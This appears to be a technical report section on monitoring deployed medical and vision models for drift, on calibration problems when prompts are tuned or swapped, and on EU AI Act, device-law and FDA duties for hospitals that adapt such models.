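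An operator can also wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If each day's images are independent, a test with a 5% false alarm rate gives two consecutive false alarms on about 0.25% of days, again roughly once a year. But waiting delays the response to real problems. A test with a 60% chance of detecting a real shift on any one day has only a 36% chance of detecting it on two given days in a row.

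Many systems use overlapping batches, such as the last 30 days of images, updated daily. Consecutive batches then share 29 days of data, so one odd week can keep an alarm on for most of a month. Requiring two alarms in a row therefore gives little protection against false alarms.

### Did alarms coincide with lost accuracy?

Drift alarms have matched losses of accuracy well in staged tests. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined changes in image records, appearance and model outputs into one score for a chest X-ray classifier. The score followed the classifier's AUC when they replaced ordinary X-rays with ones that were difficult for the classifier. But they had weighted each part of the score by how closely it followed performance on validation data that included deliberately difficult images, so some of the agreement came from the weighting.

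In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested the successor system, MMC+, on real drift in 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, taken between July 2019 and June 2021. MMC+ measures the size of the drift instead of its statistical significance. Its score crossed the alarm threshold about four weeks after the state declared a COVID-19 emergency and stayed high until the end of the study. Part of the delay arose because each batch covered 30 days.

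The classifier looked for nine findings, and the pandemic affected them differently. The table shows how often the AUC for six of them stayed within three standard deviations of its normal value:

| Finding | Without a drift alarm | During a drift alarm | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Rose |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
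| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Rose slightly |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |
| Air around the lung | 100% | 100% | Varied widely throughout |

The alarm correctly indicated that performance had become less predictable, but not whether the classifier had become better or worse. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. The alarm also missed some changes. In 29% of batches without an alarm, the AUC for an enlarged heart was outside its normal range.

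MMC+ raised no false alarms in the 234 overlapping batches before the emergency. But at least two thirds of those batches ended within the months that Merkow and colleagues had used to train the classifier or define normal conditions. The evidence also comes from a single, unusually large event, the pandemic.

Kore and colleagues found that AUC hardly changed in Ontario, perhaps partly because they averaged it over as many as 14 findings, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. In their simulated shifts, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. In both hospital studies, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have changed how radiologists wrote those reports.

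A steady AUC doesn't prove that a model is safe, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks images. If every score falls by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but fewer scores reach the threshold for a positive result. In a trial, Google's breast-screening AI ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a shift in the data made it necessary to recalibrate the system's threshold.

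### What monitoring has caught in practice

The most detailed account of routine use describes technical faults rather than falling accuracy. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) monitor 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week at the Mayo Clinic. For two of them, the weekly number of runs dropped to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer system had broken the connection.

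Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, increasingly failed to produce any output. The team eventually traced the failures to large images and thin slices from a new kind of CT scanner. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to finish a case without the algorithm's outline and 19 minutes with it. Simple counts of runs and failures were enough to find these faults, which affected patients' scans even though the model had not changed.

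*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc, relying on user feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

Drift tests are most useful for deciding when to collect labels. After an alarm, the operator can ask experts to label a random sample of recent images and then measure accuracy directly. Some random checks should continue even without an alarm, because the meaning of the labels may change without any change in the images or outputs. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal without human review.

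### Monitoring each group

Overall accuracy can hold steady while accuracy for a small group drops sharply. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the model's accuracy for them drops from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. It may not fall at all if the model improves slightly for everyone else.

Random checks are slow to reveal a drop in accuracy in a small group. Suppose experts label 100 random images a month, five of them from the group. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 86 labelled images from the group, or about 17 months. If the experts label 50 images from the group each month instead, it takes less than two months. The operator then has to weight the groups by their true sizes when calculating overall accuracy.

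Those weights also need updating. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, to match its patients. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, so 9% of all alerts are false. If the population changes to 90% women but the sample doesn't, the hospital will still measure 9%, although the true rate has risen to about 19%. A simple drift test on patients' sex would reveal the mistake.

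Drift tests may work better for some groups than for others. In Kore and colleagues' simulations, a test on images and outputs detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the batch, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. Part of the difference arose because older patients were already 62% of the population, so the extra 30% raised their share by only 11 percentage points. The test was still more sensitive to increases in the share of young patients, which it detected at less than five points.

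Testing each group separately also multiplies the false alarms. Testing ten groups daily at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 180 a year. Dividing the rate by ten, the same correction that bias audits use, brings the total back to about 18 but makes each test less sensitive. An operator can compensate by testing small groups over longer periods, such as a month instead of a day, and by choosing in advance to monitor the groups for which an undetected failure would do the most harm.

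## What changes when prompts are swapped or updated in use?

A new prompt can change a model's confidence far more than its accuracy, so a monitor's reference figures can become invalid even if the images stay the same. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image. Over 11 datasets, average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.43% to 11.6%.

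### One backbone with many prompts

Prompt methods leave the backbone frozen, so an operator can keep one copy in memory and load a different prompt and output layer for each task. A hospital might store 20 prompts, one for each kind of scan.

If a single monitor pools the results from all 20 prompts, it can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose average confidence is 95% with one prompt and 75% with another, and each is used for half of the images. The pooled average is 85%. If the first prompt's share of the images rises to 80%, the pooled average rises to 91%, although neither prompt has changed. Pooling can also hide a real fault. If confidence falls by 10 points for one of 20 equally used prompts, the pooled average falls by only half a point.

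Each prompt needs its own reference figures for confidence and predicted classes. Text prompts don't change the image embeddings, so several text prompts that receive the same images can share one embedding test. Each VP or VPT prompt needs its own test because it does change the embeddings. The operator could instead run each image through the backbone a second time without a prompt and monitor those embeddings for all tasks, but this roughly doubles the computation and can't reveal a faulty prompt.

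### How many false alarms do 20 prompts produce?

If the operator tests each of the 20 prompts daily at a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms is

20 × 365 × 0.05 = 365 a year,

or about one a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which gives each prompt a false-alarm rate of 0.25% and brings the total down to about 18 a year, but the tests then miss more real changes. A one-sided test of average confidence that has an 80% chance of detecting a certain drop at the 5% level has only about a 37% chance at 0.25%. Getting back to 80% requires just over twice as many images, which may take weeks to collect for a rarely used prompt.

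This correction works especially badly when one cause affects many prompts. If a new scanner gives ten of the 20 prompts a p-value of 0.02, none falls below 0.0025, so none of the ten raises an alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common alternative, sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05k/20. The tenth smallest only has to be below 0.025, so all ten prompts raise an alarm. However, the procedure limits only the expected share of alarms that are false, a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false alarm.

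### Prompts that update during use

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), the method behind the R-TPT defence, adjusts the prompt for each image to reduce the entropy of CLIP's average prediction over altered views of that image. CLIP then classifies the original image with the new prompt. TPT resets the prompt to the original, usually "a photo of a", before the next image.

TPT carries no changes over from one input to the next, so its behaviour stays the same over time, apart from the random choice of views. An operator can therefore collect valid reference figures by running it with tuning switched on. This doesn't work for methods such as TENT that keep their changes from one batch to the next. TENT keeps adjusting a network's weights to reduce entropy, so figures collected on Monday may not describe the model in use on Friday.

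Many monitors use falling confidence as a sign that images may have become harder, but both kinds of updating interfere with this signal, because reducing entropy raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, and it differs by nearly that much when most calibration errors are in the same direction, as they are with TPT. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Yoon and colleagues found that ECE rose from 7.4 to 21.5 points, while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. An operator who estimated accuracy from confidence could have put it at about 64%, when it was actually 42%.

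Yoon and colleagues found that calibration depends on how widely the prompt spreads out the text vectors of the classes. They measured this spread as the average distance from the centre,

ATFD = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖t_centre − tᵢ‖,

where tᵢ is the text vector for class i. Among hand-written prompts with similar accuracy, a wider spread went with a lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.76 for a ViT-B/16. Their method, C-TPT, rewards a wider spread during tuning. It reduced the ECE from 11.6 to 5.13 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

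Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, compared C-TPT with newer corrections on the same 11 datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 63.95% | 4.33 |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30 |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23 |
| SoC | 63.95% | 4.31 |
| CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28 |

SoC, another method that spreads out the text vectors, has the same average accuracy as CLIP without tuning and almost the same ECE, so on these averages the operator would do just as well without tuning.

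Liang and colleagues propose CoTS, which corrects the tuned model's confidence without changing its predicted class. It divides all the class scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, and a higher τ lowers the confidence. Temperature scaling normally needs labelled images to set τ, but CoTS chooses the value that brings the tuned model's confidence on the altered views closest to that of the original CLIP.

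This could also help with monitoring, because it ties confidence to a model that doesn't change. But the original CLIP is not always well calibrated. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, its ECE on ImageNet-A was 8.61 points before any tuning.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, replace the entropy loss itself. TPT makes the altered views more confident, even though the final prediction comes from the original image. Choi and colleagues instead minimise

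KL(p_aug ‖ p),

where p is the prediction for the original image and p_aug the average over the altered views. If the views support different classes, p_aug stays uncertain, and p has no reason to become confident. Over ten datasets, this reduced the ECE from TPT's 11.67 points to 3.65 and raised accuracy from 64.62% to 65.71%.

Changing the initial prompt also calls for new reference figures, because it can affect both calibration and accuracy. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the initial prompt improved both.

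### Learned prompts and new classes

Prompts that stay fixed after training can also have unreliable confidence, particularly on classes that were absent from training. CLIP makes it easy to add such classes, since the operator only has to type another name into the list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, trained CoOp prompts on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets and measured the ECE on both halves:

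| Correction | ECE on training classes (points) | ECE on new classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| Temperature chosen on training classes | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| Temperature chosen on new classes | 13.05 | 7.56 |
| DAC | 2.95 | 7.00 |

The prompts tended to make CLIP underconfident on the training classes and overconfident on new ones, so no single temperature suited both. Wang and colleagues propose a correction, DAC, that lowers confidence more for a new class if training has moved its text vector further from those of the training classes. It needs only the class names, not images of the new classes.

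The size of the problem varies between methods. Without correction, the ECE on new classes was 6.29 points for CoCoOp and 3.84 for PromptSRC, which trains prompts in both of CLIP's encoders. FLYP, which fine-tunes both encoders in full, had an ECE of 13.27 points, so the problem isn't unique to prompt tuning.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add two penalties during training to try to prevent the damage to calibration. One keeps the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival large and consistent across images. The other keeps the average and spread of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. On new classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.43 points for the original CLIP, 12.45 for CoOp and 4.79 for CoOp with both penalties.

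Some of that improvement may come from differences between training runs rather than from the corrections. Sharifdeen and colleagues report 81.00% accuracy on the training classes for CoOp and 83.06% for CoOp with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change which class the model ranks first, so the two figures can't come from the same trained prompt.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Prompt learning can make unfamiliar images easier to detect, even though it often makes the model's confidence less accurate. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) used Caltech101 as the familiar dataset and photographs of scenes, textures and plants from other classes as the unfamiliar images. When the detection threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images also accepted, called FPR95, fell from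 15.28% with the original CLIP to 6.41% with CoOp and 5.02% with CoCoOp.

These results don't contradict the calibration results. A detector only has to score familiar images higher than unfamiliar ones, whereas calibration requires the confidence values to be right. Ming and Li's unfamiliar images also differed greatly from Caltech101, while Wang and colleagues' new classes came from the same datasets as the training classes.

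The choice of score matters a great deal. Ming and Li got their best results with maximum concept matching (MCM), the highest softmax probability at a temperature chosen for the task. With CoOp on a ViT-B/32, FPR95 was 6.17% for MCM but 26.40% for CLIP's ordinary confidence.

Ordinary confidence depends on the differences between similarity scores, not on how high they are. With CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.25 to another gets a confidence of 99.3%. An unfamiliar image with similarities of 0.20 and 0.15 gets the same confidence. Using the highest similarity as the score would distinguish the two images, and this method gave an FPR95 of 8.35% for CoOp on a ViT-B/16.

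The Mahalanobis distance did worse, with an FPR95 of 46.34% on CLIP's image embeddings. Ming and Li point out that 16 images per class are too few to estimate the covariance matrix well. Many learned prompts are trained on no more than 16 images per class, so a distance score that works for a fully trained model may not work for them.

An operator who swaps prompts also has to reset the threshold. Ming and Li found that prompt learning moved familiar images a few degrees closer to their nearest class vector and unfamiliar ones a few degrees further away. A threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images with the old prompt would no longer pass exactly 95% with the new one.

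### Limiting false alarms while a model adapts

Sequential risk monitoring limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended it to models that update themselves. If R_k(p_k) is the expected loss of the model in use at step k, such as its error rate, the monitor follows the running average

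R̄_t = (1/t) Σₖ R_k(p_k).

It starts with labelled calibration images, which give an upper bound U on the original model's error rate. As new images arrive, it calculates a lower bound L_t on the running average and raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the extra error that the operator will tolerate. Suppose U is 20% and ε is 5 points. If the measured running average is 30% with a margin of 7 points, the true value could be as low as 23%, so there is no alarm. More data narrow the margin, and the alarm sounds once it falls below 5 points.

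An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check. An operator who recalculates it every day will eventually get one that excludes the true value by chance. Sequential monitoring uses a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. If the lower bounds fail with probability at most α_test and U fails with probability at most α_source, then

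P(a false alarm at any time) ≤ α_test + α_source.

Schirmer and colleagues set the total probability of a false alarm at 20% for the whole deployment. A daily test at the 5% level, by contrast, would almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year.

The running average makes the monitor slow to detect a late failure. If the error rate is 20% for 100 days and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 34 days to exceed 25%, even with no uncertainty in the measurements. After 300 days at 20%, it takes 101 days. Restarting the average every three months would shorten the delay, but each three-month period would have its own risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 5% per period, the risk over a year could be as high as 20%.

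Without labels, the monitor flags images on which the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its confidence, exceeds a threshold λ. For classification errors, the bound is essentially

error rate ≥ share flagged in use − share of calibration images flagged although correct.

If the monitor flags 40% of images in use, and 5% of calibration images were flagged despite correct predictions, at least 35% of the new predictions should be wrong. This assumes that the share of images flagged despite correct predictions has risen by no more than the share of images with errors that the monitor misses. The operator can't check this without labels.

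If a model becomes more confident as it adapts, its uncertainty would gradually stop exceeding a fixed λ. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled calibration images and choose a new λ that best separates its errors from its correct predictions. Repeating this for every image that TPT handles would be impractical, but a single calibration with TPT switched on should be enough, since TPT always starts from the same prompt.

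The monitor was tested with four adaptation methods, including TENT. It raised an alarm within 25 steps when the strongest level of noise was added to ImageNet photographs. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. In another test, TENT was deliberately given a very high learning rate, which made the model collapse and assign every image to the same class. The monitor detected this too, probably because the collapsed model also failed on the calibration images. A plain accuracy test on those images after each update would have revealed the same fault.

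For methods that adapt only the last layer, the monitor raised no alarm under severe shifts because its bound was too loose. Measuring the distance to the nearest class vector instead of uncertainty gave a tighter bound. Text prompt learning also changes only the class vectors, so an operator should test both measures on a prompt-adapted model before relying on either.

Adding a few true labels makes the monitor less dependent on its assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predicted labels for many images with true labels for some of them. Suppose the error rate estimated from predicted labels is 10% overall. On the images with true labels, the same method estimates 9%, but the real rate is 14%. Adding the 5-point difference to the overall estimate corrects it to 15%. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates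 in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) addresses the related problem of monitoring with a limited labeling budget.

These guarantees also depend on the data being independent, as Schirmer and colleagues assume. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related sequential test on forecasting models that adapt in use. Each label covers 96 time steps and shares 95 of them with the next, so one unusual value affects many consecutive results. The overlap breaks the test's guarantee, and false alarms can occur even when the model doesn't adapt. Consecutive video frames could cause a similar problem.

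### Inspecting concepts before and after adaptation

Another way to examine a new prompt is to compare the concepts active inside the model before and after adaptation. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. It applies 49,152 features to each image patch, so it can show which concepts are present and where they appear.

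They compared the original CLIP with MaPLe, which adds learned vectors to both the image encoder and the text encoder. Because the backbone's weights stay frozen, the same autoencoder works on both models. For each class, they counted the features that were strongly active in both models and those that became strongly active only after adaptation. The table shows four of the 11 datasets, for classes used in training:

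| Dataset | Features active in both | Newly active features | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| Human actions | 10.90 | 0.07 | 66.56% | 81.13% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| EuroSAT | 6.90 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |

Accuracy on flowers rose by nearly 32 points with almost no new features. Lim and colleagues conclude that the prompts mostly connect existing concepts to the right classes instead of introducing new ones. EuroSAT was the main exception, perhaps because satellite images differ so much from the photographs CLIP usually handles.

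PatchSAE may miss some changes. Lim and colleagues trained it on the original CLIP, so it has no features for concepts that only the adapted model represents. It also loses information. When they replaced the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%.

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to analyse stored, labelled datasets, not to monitor a model in use. Related tools are closer to monitoring. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares feature activations between two sets of images to find concepts more common in one of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses autoencoder features to detect unfamiliar images. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracks concepts through CLIP's own neurons, without an autoencoder. Across photographs of cars from different years, the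 strength of these concept signals correlated with the true shares of yellow cars (0.85) and convertibles (0.71).

A live version could show an operator what has changed, for example that more images now contain surgical tubes. But testing all 49,152 features at the 5% level would produce about 2,460 false alarms per batch, so the operator would have to choose a few concepts in advance or apply a very strict correction. The flower results show a more basic limitation, which is that a new prompt can greatly change the predictions while the active concepts stay almost the same. To detect a faulty prompt, the monitor would also have to record which classes the model predicts when each concept is present.

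### What records should the operator keep?

Every prediction should carry an identifier for the exact system that produced it. The identifier should cover the versions of the prompt and backbone, the output layer or list of class names, the preprocessing and any temperature setting. Without this record, an operator who sees confidence fall can't tell whether the images or the prompt changed.

Prompts are small enough to save even when they change constantly. Four context vectors of width 512 take about 8 kilobytes, so saving a separate prompt for each of 10,000 images a day would take about 80 megabytes a day, compared with about 340 megabytes for one copy of a ViT-Base. If each update to a prompt builds on the last, the operator can save the prompt at regular intervals, together with the update settings.

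Where privacy rules allow, the operator should also keep the reference images, not just their summary statistics. Before switching prompts, the operator can then run the old and new prompts on the same images. Any difference in confidence, predicted classes or accuracy must come from the prompt, and the new prompt's results become the monitor's reference figures.

An operator can also detect an unannounced change to the backbone by running the same reference images regularly, because their outputs should otherwise stay the same. Xiao and colleagues describe BlackVIP, a method that learns prompts for models available only through an online service, where the operator can't inspect the weights. If the service replaces its backbone, every prompt trained for the old one may stop working properly.

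The operator needs a way to return to an earlier prompt. This means keeping the matching backbone, output layer and alarm thresholds with it, because old thresholds may not suit a newer system. Going back isn't always safe, since a false alarm could lead the operator to discard useful adaptation, and an old prompt may do worse on images from a new scanner. If there is time, the operator should first compare both prompts on a small labelled sample of recent images.

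## What do laws and standards ask of those who adapt a vision model?

Under European Union (EU) law, a hospital that adapts a medical image model can become legally responsible for testing the whole system, even if it trains only a tiny prompt. This depends on how the change affects the system's purpose and performance, not on how many parameters the hospital trained.

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The software uses a frozen ViT-Base and does badly on images from the hospital's new portable X-ray machines. The hospital's data team uses VPT to train ten prompt vectors for each layer on 10,000 of its own X-rays. Together, these vectors are only about 0.11% of the size of the backbone. Who has to test the adapted model, and for what?

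### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as most diagnostic software. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The hospital starts out as a deployer, an organisation that uses the system.

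Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The duty applies to the whole system, so a robustness score for the backbone alone would not be enough. But the Act sets no minimum score, list of corruptions or attack strength. Technical standards are meant to supply these details. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

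Article 10 requires training and test images to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and address them. The hospital's 10,000 X-rays would count as training data. Staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so those X-rays may represent other patients poorly.

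A bias audit may need sensitive records, such as patients' ethnic origin. A new Article 4a allows both providers and deployers to use such records to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they may not share the records with anyone else. A hospital relying on this article therefore couldn't send the records to its supplier and would have to run that part of the audit itself. It must also delete the records once it has corrected the bias, even though the next prompt will need a new audit.

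Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and report serious problems. The Act doesn't specify a drift test or an alarm threshold.

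### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* notes that the 2028 date covers most medical devices that use AI. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed.

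EU medical device law already applies. It requires the manufacturer to show that the software is safe and performs as intended, and to monitor its performance after sale. So the hospital can't treat the period before August 2028 as free of obligations.

Products already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may matter to a public hospital.

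The amended Act doesn't specify whether a new prompt is a significant design change. A new prompt leaves the backbone's weights the same but can transform the results, as Bahng and colleagues' border prompt did for CLIP on house numbers. If regulators count new prompts as significant changes, a supplier could keep its exemption by leaving an old prompt in place after the hospital's scanners have changed, which would be bad for patients.

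### When a new prompt makes the hospital a provider

According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer can take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1) in three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules) and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance are not substantial modifications.

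If the hospital trains a prompt to find tuberculosis instead of collapsed lungs, it has clearly changed the system's purpose. The prompt for portable X-rays is a harder case because it keeps the purpose but may alter accuracy, robustness and differences in performance between groups of patients. The hospital has to test the system to find out whether the prompt affects compliance, and therefore whether the hospital has become the provider.

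Device law sets a lower bar. Anyone who changes a device on the market so that its compliance *may* be affected takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The table applies both laws to the X-ray software, assuming that the AI Act's duties have begun:

| Change | Who is responsible | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Supplier | The whole system before sale; the hospital monitors its own use |
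| The supplier trains a prompt as planned in the first assessment | Supplier | Whatever the plan specifies |
| The supplier trains an unplanned prompt that affects compliance | Supplier | The whole modified system, in a new assessment |
| The hospital trains a prompt for portable X-rays | Hospital, if the prompt affects compliance | The whole modified system, including differences between groups |
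| The hospital trains a prompt to find tuberculosis | Hospital | The whole system for its new purpose, with new clinical evidence |

When a hospital becomes the provider, the original supplier must share technical documents, known limitations and the ways the system fails, and give access for testing where relevant, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That exception would suit the supplier of a general image model, but hardly the supplier of X-ray software that is already high-risk.

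Device law also has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements, review its experience with the device, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, but it doesn't need an outside assessment. The AI Act's product category covers only devices that require such an assessment, so the hospital's prompted system might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the same prompt from a supplier would fall within them.

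### Could training a prompt reach the compute threshold?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Someone who modifies such a model can become its provider too, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives the threshold as a third of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk.

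Training under 1% of the parameters can use far more than 1% of the compute of full training. To adjust a prompt in the first layer, the software has to run every image forward through the frozen network and carry the gradient back through it. For a network with N weights and images of T tokens, each of these steps takes about 2NT operations per image. Full training needs another 2NT to calculate changes to the weights. Prompt training skips only that step, so it uses about 4NT operations per image instead of 6NT, or two thirds as many.

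If the developer shows the network V images while training the prompt, counting repeats, and the original training used V₀, then

share of original compute ≈ (4NT × V)/(6NT × V₀) = (2/3) × V/V₀.

Adaptation exceeds one third of the original training compute only if it shows the network more than half as many images as the original training did, counting repeats. CLIP's original training made 32 passes through 400 million images, or 12.8 billion in total. A hospital that makes 100 passes through 10,000 X-rays shows the network one million images, which takes about 0.005% of CLIP's training compute. The hospital would need about 640,000 passes to reach the threshold.

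The hospital's training is even further below the fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP. With 86 million weights and 197 tokens per image, it takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 490,000 times less. Training a prompt for a much larger model that writes X-ray reports would also fall below the threshold. With seven billion weights, 1,000 tokens per example and a million examples, it would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,200 times less than the threshold.

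Most image classifiers would not fall under these rules. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. CLIP compares images with sentences but generates neither, and a ViT classifier only outputs class scores.

Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. The amended Article 25(4) exempts parts offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. A hospital that builds on an open image backbone may therefore be fully responsible for the system but have no right to help from the backbone's maker.

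### Planning changes in advance in the United States

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get approval for future updates before making them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and once it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without a new application. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

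A plan has three parts. The description of modifications specifies what may change and whether the change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The manufacturer has to set pass marks in advance and keep test data separate from training data. If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

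A new prompt could fit well into such a plan. The supplier might specify that it will retrain only the prompt vectors for portable X-rays of adults and leave the backbone, preprocessing and intended use unchanged. A prompt for tuberculosis would not fit, because the device must keep its intended use. The prompt that the hospital trained itself would not fit either, because the plan covers only changes by the manufacturer. The supplier could instead include local updates in its plan and train a prompt for each hospital.

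The pass marks determine how much work each update takes. Suppose the software currently finds 90% of collapsed lungs, and the plan requires the 95% confidence interval for a new prompt to be entirely above 85%. If the new prompt is as good as the old one, the test needs about 280 X-rays with a collapsed lung to give it an 80% chance of passing. If 2% of X-rays show the condition, someone would have to search about 14,000 to find that many. Applying the same pass mark separately to men and women would double those numbers.

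The FDA has been less specific about monitoring in real use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to include a monitoring plan in their applications. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. This request created no new duty, but manufacturers already have to report serious malfunctions and injuries.

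### Voluntary standards and documentation

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends testing for security and bias, and monitoring deployed systems, including their pretrained models. For the hospital, this would mean checking whether the supplier has changed the backbone its prompt relies on. The framework sets no pass marks, so two organisations can both follow it and reach different decisions about the same prompt.

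ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) is a narrower international standard that sets out how to measure and report differences in performance between demographic groups in biometric systems, such as face recognition. A company that adapts a face recognition model could follow it to make its results comparable with those of other products. The standard doesn't cover chest X-rays, but the hospital could borrow its approach of reporting each type of error for each group.

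Model cards are the usual form of public documentation. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that describe a model's intended uses, training data and test results, including results for separate groups and combinations of groups. They wrote about complete models, but a prompt is useless without its backbone, so a card for the hospital's prompt should give results for the combined system and identify the exact backbone and preprocessing.

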